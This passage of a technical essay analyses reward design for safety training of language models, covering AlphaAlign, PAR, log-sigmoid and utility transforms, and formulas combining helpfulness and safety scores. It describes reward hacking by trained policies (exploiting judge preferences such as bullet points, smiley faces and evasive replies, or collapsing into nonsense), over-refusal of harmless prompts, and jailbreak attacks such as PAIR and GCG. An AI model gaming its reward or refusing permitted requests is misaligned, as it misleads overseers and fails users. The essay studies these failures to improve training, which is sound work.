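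*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this amplification as a benefit, because it lets GRPO keep a reliable training signal when rewards are sparse. That makes sense for 0-or-1 rewards. If one answer in eight is safe, it is meaningfully different from the other seven, and a large advantage helps the policy learn from a rare success. But a reward model's scores almost never tie exactly. Eight equally good letters will still get slightly different scores, and normalisation turns those differences into full-sized rewards.

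If the differences are random, they should roughly cancel out over many groups, although they make training noisier. A consistent preference in the judge remains. Suppose a reward model slightly favours letters with bullet points. This has little effect on the order of letters that differ greatly in quality, but when they are all about equally good, it can determine which one earns the reward, and the policy learns to use bullet points.

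This problem could get worse as training continues. Once the policy refuses every harmful prompt in the correct format, the safety rewards for those refusals are all equal, so it learns nothing more from them. The helpfulness rewards don't level off, because normalisation rescales whatever differences remain. If the policy's answers to each prompt become more alike, these rewards will depend on smaller and smaller differences. Zhang and colleagues report substantial gains in under 200 training steps, so they may have stopped before the problem became serious.

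### Does clipping protect weaker answers?

Zhang and colleagues clip the reward at zero to avoid penalising answers that are safe but not very good. They reason that negative helpfulness rewards could interfere with the signal from the safety reward.

A reward of zero can still make an answer less likely, however, because PPO subtracts the value function's prediction from the reward. In the cover-letter example, the helpfulness rewards for the eight answers total 2.67, an average of 0.33, and a well-trained value function would predict about this much. The letter that scored 0 and the two that scored 1 therefore get advantages of about −0.33 from the helpfulness reward, so the update makes them less likely. The two letters that scored 2 get advantages close to zero. Only the best two get a clear push upwards, so a letter has to score well above the group's average for training to reinforce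 it.

The safety reward softens this a little, because the refusal's penalty lowers the average total reward, which raises every advantage. If *r_a* were 1, one refusal in eight would lower the average by 0.125, and the three weakest letters would still get negative advantages, but of −0.21 instead of −0.33.

Suppose instead that refusals still get zero but the other answers keep their negative values. The average helpfulness reward becomes 0.29, and the advantages change as follows:

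| Letter's raw score | Advantage with clipping | Advantage without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.33 | −0.63 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.04 |
| 3 | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| 5 | +1.00 | +1.04 |

These figures cover only the helpfulness reward. Clipping halves the penalty for the worst letter but slightly lowers the reward for the average letters. It also gives the same reward to a letter that scored 0 and one that scored 1, so the policy can't learn from that difference.

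Clipping ensures that any answer to a harmless prompt earns at least *r_a* more than a refusal in the same format. Without it, a very poor answer could earn less than a refusal, and the policy could learn that refusing is safer than attempting a difficult request. For example, if *r_a* is 1, an incoherent answer with a *z* of −2 would get a total of *r_f* − 2, while a refusal would get *r_f* − 1. This could not happen if *r_a* were larger than 2.65, because *z* can't go below −2.65. Whether AlphaAlign needs clipping depends on the value of *r_a*, which is unpublished.

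### How Zhang and colleagues trained the models

The training set contained 3,000 harmful prompts from the SCoT data, half of them rewritten to disguise their intent or change their wording, and 3,000 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions. Because Zhang and colleagues also trained on the harmless prompts from XSTest and their harmful counterparts, they couldn't use XSTest to measure over-refusal. They used harmless questions from another dataset, CoCoNot, instead.

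AlphaAlign trains with PPO for up to two passes through the data, with a batch size of 16. If the batch size counts prompts, 200 steps would cover 3,200 of them, about half the training set. PPO places the total reward on the last token of the output and uses the value function's predictions to assign credit to earlier tokens. These include the safety reasoning, which neither the refusal check nor the reward model takes as input. The paper's objective has no KL penalty.

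Zhang and colleagues evaluated the model every ten steps and kept the best version. They don't specify which test they used to choose it. If that test overlapped with the benchmarks in their results, the scores are somewhat inflated.

### Results on three models

The table gives the scores before and after training for three instruction-tuned models. Lower is better for attack success, and higher is better for accuracy on CoCoNot.

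| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, attack success | 3.51% → 0.31% | 6.07% → 0.31% | 1.91% → 0% |
| AdvBench, attack success | 0.96% → 0% | 1.73% → 0% | 0.19% → 0% |
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 31.6% → 6.38% | 13.98% → 2.43% | 27.05% → 0.30% |
| JailbreakTrigger, attack success | 27.6% → 3.75% | 8.75% → 1.5% | 18.75% → 0.25% |
| PAIR, attack success | 67.69% → 4.61% | 10.76% → 0.57% | 44.42% → 0.19% |
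| GCG, attack success | 49.04% → 0.77% | 13.24% → 0.76% | 10.96% → 0% |
| CoCoNot, accuracy on harmless prompts | 88.92% → 91.29% | 88.91% → 91.29% | 96.31% → 93.14% |

AdvBench consists of blunt harmful requests, which the models already refused almost every time, so the jailbreak tests are more informative. In PAIR, an attacking language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request to get past the target model's defences. GCG adds a string of text that an algorithm has optimised for the same purpose. The success rate of both attacks fell by more than 90% for all three models.

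These figures warrant some caution for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues describe applying PAIR and GCG to AdvBench to create two new benchmarks. If they generated the attacks once and reused them, the trained models never faced attacks designed for them. Second, the evaluation used the refusal check from training, followed by Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. If matching the phrase list was enough to count as safe, harmful answers containing "I'm sorry" would have passed. The rival methods went through the same evaluation, but their training had not rewarded them for matching those phrases.

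AlphaAlign reduced over-refusal in the two smaller models, but it made the larger Qwen model less willing to answer harmless questions, raising its error rate on CoCoNot from 3.7% to 6.9%. Circuit breakers, a method that interrupts harmful outputs by changing the model's internal activations, scored higher than AlphaAlign on CoCoNot for both Llama (93.12%) and the larger Qwen (98.94%). But it was weaker against direct harmful requests, and it raised the larger Qwen's attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 1.91% to 5.75%.

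Zhang and colleagues also argue that AlphaAlign teaches models to reason about harm instead of memorising refusals. After training, a small Qwen model was more likely to use words such as "illegal" near the start of its output and less likely to use words such as "here", which often open a compliant answer. This change is weak evidence, since the template instructs the model to begin with safety reasoning. A better test is to force the response to begin with "Sure, here is". According to the summary of the conference version, this attack succeeded 17.2% of the time against a model trained on examples of refusals and 2.4% against one trained with AlphaAlign.

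### What happened to general ability

Zhang and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and AlpacaEval.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, change in points | −0.1 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| GSM8K, change in points | +4.4 | −8.3 | +2.9 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against the untuned model | 56.7% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

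The AlpacaEval column in the paper lists 50.0 for every model, followed by a gain of 6.7, 10.0 or 7.9 points. Each trained model was compared with its own untuned version, and 50% is what a model would score against itself. Llama's 10-point gain means that a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 60% of comparisons. These win rates can't be compared with ordinary AlpacaEval scores, which measure models against a shared reference. They also don't show that Llama is a better assistant than either Qwen model, because each model was compared with a different baseline.

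AlpacaEval is also the test most similar to the training reward, since both use an automated judge to assess the quality of open-ended answers. Some of the gain could come from preferences the two judges share, even if people saw no improvement.

GSM8K problems have correct answers, so scores don't depend on a judge's taste. Zhang and colleagues say AlphaAlign maintains or even improves general ability, but Llama's loss of 8.3 points on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as noise. The same model made the largest gain on AlpacaEval, so judged helpfulness can evidently rise while maths ability falls substantially. One model is not enough to show that the helpfulness reward caused the loss. The safety reasoning before each answer or the safety training itself could also be responsible.

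### Which part of the reward matters?

Zhang and colleagues tested the helpfulness reward by training a model without it while keeping the safety reward. That model had worse general ability, and the helpfulness reward did not appear to weaken safety. They attribute the helpfulness reward's success to normalisation, which separates good answers from mediocre ones, and to clipping, which they believe keeps the safety signal stable.

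The experiment in the July 2025 paper does not favour either explanation, because it removed the reward model, the normalisation and the clipping together. A reward on a fixed scale might have worked just as well. Separating the effects would require at least two more training runs, one with normalisation but no clipping and one with the raw scores multiplied by a constant.

Zhang and colleagues apparently included a test closer to this when they presented their work at ICLR in 2026. According to the third-party summary, a version of AlphaAlign without normalisation was less robust and preserved only some of the model's general ability, because the high variance of the raw scores made training unstable. That explanation is plausible, since the best letter in the cover-letter example would get 5 points instead of 1.33, which could easily outweigh a safety reward of 1. But the summary gives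 no figures for the comparison and mentions no separate test of clipping.

The safety reward may be enough if safety is the only goal. Zhang and colleagues used only this reward to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B, in a version they call AlphaAlign-Zero. They found large safety gains, and the over-refusal rate kept falling during training. *Self-ReSET* (2026) likewise uses a single reward, which is 1 if a response meets the prompt's safety and non-refusal requirements and 0 otherwise. Rewards like these teach a policy when to answer, but they give a careless answer the same score as an excellent one.

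### A test by another team

In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with AlphaAlign to compare it with their own method. The table shows the results before and after this training. Attack success is the average of four safety benchmarks, and general ability is the average of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, which test knowledge, science and mathematics.

| Model | Attack success | XSTest compliance | General ability |
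|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3% → 6.1% | 92.0% → 82.4% | 24.7 → 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5% → 8.0% | 94.4% → 84.0% | 43.8 → 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9% → 3.7% | 96.4% → 86.8% | 51.8 → 49.4 |

Wu and colleagues reproduced the safety gains, including on a 14-billion-parameter model, twice the size of the largest in the original experiments. However, the claim that AlphaAlign avoids a trade-off did not hold up. All three models refused about 25 more of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, an increase of about 10 percentage points. This is especially surprising if Wu and colleagues used the original training set, which contains XSTest. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also lost 5.8 points on MATH, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a gain of 2.9 points on the easier GSM8K.

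The replication was imperfect. Wu and colleagues were comparing AlphaAlign with their own method, and developers often tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. Differences in training data or reward sizes could also explain the extra refusals. Both papers list an author named Xiang Wang, so the two teams may not be fully independent. If they do overlap, unfamiliarity with AlphaAlign is a less likely explanation for the poor result.

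PolicyAlign uses no helpfulness reward. It shows one copy of the model a written safety policy and trains a second copy, which does not see the policy, to match the first copy's token probabilities. All the training prompts are harmful. Wu and colleagues report that the resulting models complied with 88.8% to 90.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, several points more than the AlphaAlign models, and kept their general ability almost unchanged. In these experiments, staying close to the original model's behaviour preserved helpfulness better than rewarding helpfulness did. The PolicyAlign models also had lower average attack success rates than the AlphaAlign models.

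## Putting helpfulness scores on a fixed scale

AlphaAlign's helpfulness reward depends on which other answers the policy sampled, so the best of eight terrible answers can receive as high a reward as the best of eight superb ones. The alternative is to convert every raw score with one formula that stays the same across prompts and throughout training. A reward of 0.9 would then mean the same thing at the last step as at the first. This is hard because a reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt and have no upper limit.

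### Llama 2's reward

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023 with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A sigmoid function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), converted each raw score to a number between 0 and 1. For each answer, the training program used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

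Suppose an untagged prompt draws bomb-making instructions that score 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety. The answer's reward is 0.05. The switch therefore avoids the scale problem only when the safety model gives an unsafe answer a low enough score. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below the safety threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score. The reward also jumps at the threshold, so an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while one with 0.16 might get 0.95.

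Meta then applied the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which reverses the sigmoid and turns 0.50 back into 0 and 0.88 back into 2. Meta therefore used the 0-to-1 scale for the threshold but trained on scores with no upper limit.

Meta whitened the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty. Without a step like this, a penalty that suits scores between −1 and 1 would hardly restrain a policy whose scores ranged from −50 to 50.

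Whitening usually works on one batch at a time, so it does not produce a fixed scale. A raw score of 3 becomes +1 in a batch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Later in training, when the mean has risen to 4 and the standard deviation has fallen to 1, the same score becomes −1. The code in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) has an option to add the mean back after dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the rise in the average score.

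A batch also mixes prompts of different difficulty. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that answers to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages when the baseline comes from the whole batch. PPO's value function can correct for this if it learns to predict the usual score for answers to each prompt.

Some developers fix the mean and standard deviation before training, a practice that *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes from whitening. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source PPO programs take the two numbers from a calibration dataset. This is the simplest fixed scale, but because it is linear, it leaves the prompt constants in place and rewards each further point equally for excellent and poor answers.

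### Comparing each answer with a reference

Subtracting the score of another answer to the same prompt removes the prompt's constant. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, take this reference answer from the policy's starting version. They put the difference between the two scores, the margin, through a sigmoid:

$$R = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

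This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the reward is the reward model's estimated probability that the new answer is better than the reference. Fu and colleagues call the method Preference As Reward, or PAR. When there are several reference answers, they average the probabilities.

Suppose the reference cover letter scores 1. Letters that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 then receive rewards of 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.98, and a refusal that scores −6 receives 0.001. Unlike in AlphaAlign, the refusal doesn't affect the letters' rewards. If all the gaps between the letters' scores were a hundred times smaller, every letter would receive between 0.49 and 0.51, so trivial differences in score would produce only trivial differences in reward. The average reward also shows progress, since it starts near 0.5 and rises as the judge rates the policy's responses more highly.

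*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the natural logarithm of the same probability, log σ(margin). The table compares the two.

| Margin over the reference | Sigmoid | Gain over the row above | Log-sigmoid | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | – | −2.13 | – |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.69 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
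| 4 | 0.98 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

The raw score rises by two points with each row, so using it directly as the reward would make every step count equally. Both transformations increase the reward much more when a poor answer improves to the level of the reference than when a good answer improves from 2 to 4.

The log-sigmoid and the sigmoid differ on very bad answers. Raising a score from −6 to −4 increases the reward by 1.98 with the log-sigmoid but only 0.02 with the sigmoid, which is flat at both ends. PAR uses the sigmoid, so it gives almost no extra reward for improving a very bad answer to a less bad one.

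Wang and colleagues derive the logarithm from a definition of what training should achieve. They call an answer good if the judge would prefer it to the reference. The trained policy should match the original policy with only its good answers kept, so training should multiply each answer's original probability by its chance of being good. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^*u*, where *u* is the reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The two multipliers match if *u* is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good.

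For example, if two answers would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, their raw scores differ by 2.3. Training on raw scores would multiply the second answer's probability relative to the first's by *e*^2.3, or about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid would multiply it by 1.01. Few users would notice a difference between these answers, and a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

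### Why adding log-sigmoids works like "and"

Wang and colleagues use the same transformation to combine helpfulness and safety. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the two judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum would not favour either. But the first answer has an 81% chance of being good on both counts, compared with only 45% for the second, so training on the sum of log-sigmoids makes the first about 1.8 times as likely relative to the second.

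Adding PAR's sigmoids does not have this effect. In the next table, both answers respond to a risky question, and the margins are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness margin | Safety margin | Sum of margins | Sum of sigmoids | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | +4 | −4 | 0 | 1.00 | −4.04 |
| Cautious partial answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| Bare refusal | −4 | +4 | 0 | 1.00 | −4.04 |

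Only the log-sigmoids give the cautious answer a different score from the instructions. They also give the bare refusal the same score as the instructions, because the formula treats helpfulness and safety symmetrically and the refusal is as unhelpful as the instructions are dangerous. That tie would be a serious fault if the request were for help building a bomb.

A developer can correct it by changing the references. If the helpfulness reference scored two points lower, the refusal's margins would be −2 and +4 and its total −2.15, while the instructions would still get −4.02. Responses exceed a low reference easily, so helpfulness stops mattering sooner and safety determines the result in more cases. Wang and colleagues adjust references instead of weights, which they consider hard to interpret in a sum of logarithms.

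The independence assumption is questionable because a judge who thinks a request is innocent may rate the same answer both more helpful and safer than a judge who suspects the user's motives. The product of the two scores would then misstate the chance that the answer is both helpful and safe. A general tendency for helpful answers to be less safe would not violate the assumption, which concerns judgements of a single answer.

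### Tests of the log-sigmoid and PAR

To test the log-sigmoid, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO for 20,000 steps. Two reward models, each with 220 million parameters, learned from Anthropic's human preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reference for helpfulness was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 samples. The reference for harmlessness was a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

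The transformed reward produced better policies than the raw one on both aims at every distance from the starting policy, whether judged by a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model. These policies also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models rewarded. Both steps of the method were necessary, since subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made results worse.

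To test helpfulness and harmlessness together, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of log-sigmoids with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. An answer won if it beat the starting policy's median on both. The sum of log-sigmoids produced more wins, even when the policy had moved too little for much reward hacking. They credit this to the "and" effect. They found the same advantage without training, when they sampled up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward.

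Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 prompts. The reward model chose the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on AlpacaEval, corrected for answer length.

| Reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
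| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 69.9% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

Training on the raw score made the model collapse. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the final model wrote about "captivating cosmic threads". Dividing the score by a running standard deviation did not prevent the collapse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had earlier found that PPO training progressed similarly with and without reward scaling.

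The model trained with PAR stayed good, which gave a developer more time to stop training, but it was no better than the raw score's best model. The extra time is useful because a developer may not notice the collapse while the judge's scores are still rising. Fu and colleagues say that PAR beat its rivals by at least five percentage points, but the running minimum and maximum came within 3.8 points of it on this measure and 4.4 points without the length correction.

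They attribute the collapse mainly to PPO's value function, which struggles to predict very large rewards and so produces erratic advantages. Another explanation is that compressing scores into the range from 0 to 1 gives the KL penalty more influence relative to the reward. All the methods used the same small penalty weight, and in a separate test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking. Rescaling the scores linearly with a running minimum and maximum was enough to prevent collapse for one pass. It failed during a second pass, while PAR held up, so PAR's curve may matter in longer runs.

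The same difference in size may explain the log-sigmoid's poor final result. Well below the reference, each extra point of raw score adds close to one point of log-sigmoid reward, but at most 0.25 points of PAR reward. With equal penalty weights, the log-sigmoid pushes the policy twice as hard as PAR when an answer scores the same as the reference, and about eight times as hard when it scores two points below. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using smaller penalties with the transformed reward and comparing policies that had moved equally far. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the shape of the curve matters, although neither team tested a large model.

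### A transformation from economics

Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply this assumption to rewards. In the version they chose, a raw score *r* becomes

$$R = \begin{cases} \ln(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

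where *τ* is the score of a satisfactory answer and *β* sets the penalty for falling short. With their values of *τ* = 0 and *β* = 2, scores of −2, 0, 2 and 4 become −4, 0, 1.10 and 1.61. The curve keeps rising, so it saturates much more slowly than a sigmoid.

In their main test, they transformed only the harmlessness reward and added it to the raw helpfulness reward. They trained one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on this sum and another on the sum of the two raw rewards. An automated judge found the first model more harmless in 34% of comparisons, less harmless in 11%, and equally harmless in 55%. The first model won 52% of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties. Reward hacking still appeared in training for both rewards, including evasive replies that raised the harmlessness score and smiley faces that raised the helpfulness score.

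These results are weaker than they look. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also applied the transformation to the helpfulness reward, with many settings. Some of these settings reduce the formula to *r* − *τ*, which only adds a constant to every score and should not change which policy is best. Yet adding 3 gave win rates of 75% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, the same as in the main test once ties are left out. Adding 5 gave 47% and 57%. A constant can affect early training, before the value function has learned to predict it, but that effect has nothing to do with diminishing returns. The main result could have come from the same kind of instability.

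The formula also uses one threshold for every prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this more principled and scalable than setting a separate reference for each prompt. But the prompt constants then determine which answers fall on the steep part of the curve, and Wang and colleagues found that a constant reference hurt performance.

### Saturation and the choice of reference

Once the policy easily beats the reference, a fixed scale barely rewards further improvement. An answer 4 points above the reference earns 0.982 from PAR, and one 6 points above earns 0.998. This is partly intended. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted preference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, after which the policy's actual win rate fell. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.4 points, so larger differences may not be worth rewarding with this reward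 model.

A developer who wants further progress can replace the old reference answers with better ones from the current policy, but a score of 0.88 would then mean something different than it did at the start of training.

A poor reference answer saturates the reward. If the starting model refuses a harmless request for a cover letter and the refusal scores −6, letters that score 0 and 5 earn rewards of 0.998 and 0.99998. The policy learns to answer but learns almost nothing about writing a good letter. Saturation is most likely on harmless prompts that look dangerous, where refusals also distort AlphaAlign's group comparison. Fu and colleagues found that one reference answer worked about as well as ten, but they trained on ordinary conversations, where refusals are probably rare.

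Quantile rewards do not depend on the size of the margin. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) rewards an answer with the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that matches or beats 15 of 20 references gets 0.75, whatever the prompt or the judge's original scale. *InfAlign* (2024) starts from a similar ranking and then transforms it.

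This scale saturates too, since every answer that beats all the references gets 1. With a single reference, the reward can only be 0 or 1. Matrenok and colleagues still found that one reference was enough when the training answers came from a stronger model, but more references helped when the answers came from the starting model. Their best Llama model won 50.6% of length-corrected AlpacaEval comparisons after training on one dataset and 49.8% after training on another, compared with 49.2% and 47.0% for the best rival method. With Mistral 7B, the method performed about as well as the best rival. The method learns from stored answers, so these results don't show how quantile rewards would work with PPO or GRPO.

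### What GRPO leaves of a fixed scale

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fu and colleagues prove that this cancels any linear rescaling of a single reward, including whitening, fixed calibration constants, and subtracting a reference score without then applying a nonlinear function.

A curve changes the spacing of the scores, and part of that change remains in the advantages. The table shows the advantages for two groups of four answers, one with both weak and strong answers and the other with only strong ones.

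| Group | Margin | From raw scores | From sigmoids | From log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | −2 | −1.34 | −1.47 | −1.65 |
| Mixed | 0 | −0.45 | −0.35 | +0.06 |
| Mixed | 2 | +0.45 | +0.76 | +0.73 |
| Mixed | 4 | +1.34 | +1.06 | +0.86 |
| Strong | 4 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −1.64 |
| Strong | 5 | −0.45 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Strong | 6 | +0.45 | +0.68 | +0.68 |
| Strong | 7 | +1.34 | +0.91 | +0.91 |

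In both groups, the curves strengthen the push away from the worst answer and weaken the push towards the best one. The order of the answers stays the same, but the reward loses its fixed meaning. An answer with a margin of 4 gets a positive advantage in the mixed group and a strongly negative one in the strong group, although the reward model gives it a 98% chance of beating the reference in both.

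Saturation also disappears. The strong group's sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.017, but its advantages are as large overall as the mixed group's. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that fixed transformations can't repair a group whose scores are nearly tied.

The curves also differ for groups in which every response is very bad. If the margins are −7, −6, −5 and −4, the log-sigmoid is almost straight, so the advantages are nearly the same as with raw scores. The sigmoid gives advantages of −0.91, −0.68, −0.05 and +1.64, so PAR's weak incentive to improve very bad answers becomes a strong push towards the least bad one.

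The sigmoid still limits the effect of high outliers. For the earlier scores of 1, 2, 3 and 30, the first three advantages were −0.66, −0.58 and −0.49. With a sigmoid and a reference that scores 2, they spread out to −1.31, −0.46 and +0.39.

Saturation returns only when the differences between rewards are so small that they round to zero, or when they are small compared with a constant in the denominator. Programs often add such a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If it is 0.0001, sigmoid rewards for margins of 10 to 13 produce advantages about a seventh of the size they would have without it.

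In a GRPO test with groups of five, Fu and colleagues found that PAR was only slightly better than the raw score, and neither reward led to hacking. They attribute this to the absence of a value function. The improvement could also be small because normalisation cancels most of the transformation.

A developer can keep the fixed scale by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The sigmoid advantages would then range from −0.50 to +0.36 in the mixed group and from −0.011 to +0.006 in the strong one. The strong group would have little influence on the update, which is the purpose of the transformation.

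Transforming scores before adding them also affects the advantages, even after full group normalisation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that rescaling the parts of a sum can reverse which of two answers GRPO favours. In the example of the risky question, the dangerous instructions and the cautious answer had equal sums of raw margins, so if they were the only two answers in a group, both advantages would be zero. Adding the log-sigmoids of the margins instead would give the instructions an advantage of −1 and the cautious answer +1.

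## Combining the helpfulness score with the safety score

Even when helpfulness and safety are both scored from 0 to 1, the training program has to combine the scores into a single reward. It can add them, multiply them, use the lower of the two, or reward helpfulness only in answers that are safe enough. The choice matters most for dual-use requests, which can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose, because the policy can answer them in more or less detail.

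### Four formulas for one request

Suppose a user asks how to ignite fireworks from a distance, which could help with a public display or with a bomb. The policy samples four answers. The table gives invented scores for their helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), and the reward under each formula. In this example, the constraint sets the reward to *h* if *s* is at least 0.9, and to zero otherwise.

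| Answer | *h* | *s* | Sum | Product | Minimum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline answer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither the full answer nor the bare refusal ranks first under any formula. Extra detail can make up for a mild safety violation under the product and the minimum, but not under the constraint, and the sum produces a tie.

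These results change if a developer rescales the helpfulness score and leaves the safety score alone. The next table shows which answer wins.

| Helpfulness score used | Sum | Product | Minimum | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | Borderline and partial tie | Borderline | Borderline | Partial |
| 10*h* | Full | Borderline | Partial and refusal tie | Partial |
| *h* + 0.5 | Borderline and partial tie | Partial | Partial | Partial |
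| 0.5 + 0.5*h* | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The scale of the helpfulness score affects which answer has the highest sum. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 makes safety count a tenth as much in the sum, but doesn't change the order of the products. The order of the products does depend on the score's zero point. Adding 0.5 to helpfulness raises every sum by 0.5, but raises each product by 0.5 times the safety score, so safer answers gain more. With helpfulness rescaled to 0.5 + 0.5*h*, the partial answer's product is 0.80 and the borderline answer's is 0.665.

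A developer can move the zero point by accident. If a judge rates helpfulness from 0 to 10, the borderline answer gets a combined score of 6.3 and the partial answer gets 6.0. If the same judge uses a scale from 1 to 10, their helpfulness ratings become 9.1 and 6.4, and the partial answer gets the higher combined score, 6.40 to 6.37.

Multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score can favour unsafe answers when the helpfulness score is negative. Suppose a reward model gives a poor answer a raw score of −2. With a safety score of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, the product is −2 if the answer is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so the policy gets a higher reward for being unsafe. Group-normalised scores have the same problem, because every below-average answer gets a negative score. Multiplying the scores therefore requires a helpfulness score that can't go below zero.

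The Beacon method uses the minimum of the two scores. This requires the scores to be comparable, since the reward depends on which one is lower. Raising the higher score doesn't change the reward, so the borderline answer would get 0.7 with any helpfulness score from 0.7 to 1.

Under the constraint, rescaling helpfulness doesn't change which answer gets the highest reward as long as the scores stay positive, but moving the threshold can. With a threshold of 0.7, the borderline answer would get the highest reward. As with Llama 2's switch, the reward jumps at the threshold, so a small error by the safety judge can determine whether an answer receives its full helpfulness score or zero.

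If the four answers form a GRPO group, the products give the borderline answer an advantage of +1.04 and the partial answer +0.94, so the update reinforces both almost equally. The bare refusal gets −0.82. With 0.5 + 0.5*h*, however, the refusal's advantage becomes +0.15, and the policy learns to refuse more often. Moving the zero point to discourage mild violations can therefore cause over-refusal.

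### What an unsafe answer is worth

If *s* is the probability that an answer is safe, then *h* × *s* is its expected helpfulness when unsafe answers count as zero. This gives an unsafe answer the same value as a safe but useless one, even though most people would consider working bomb instructions much worse than a useless reply.

Suppose an unsafe answer is worth −*H* instead. The expected value is then

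$$s\,h - (1 - s)\,H = s\,(h + H) - H$$

The final −*H* is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the order. Adding a constant *H* to helpfulness before multiplying is therefore equivalent to scoring an unsafe answer *H* below a useless one. In the fireworks example, the partial answer scores higher than the borderline one once *H* exceeds 0.1, and at *H* = 2 even the bare refusal does. The rescaled score 0.5 + 0.5*h* is half of *h* + 1, which corresponds to *H* = 1, so it places an unsafe answer as far below a useless one as a perfect answer is above it.

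A sum of log-sigmoids is also a product in disguise, and its reference answers set the zero point indirectly.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward calculated by multiplying the helpfulness score by the safety score. OpenAI had previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made their behaviour depend too much on wording. The earlier model o3 gave detailed specifications when asked a dry engineering question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance, but refused when a request for the same information began with "Tell me how to light".

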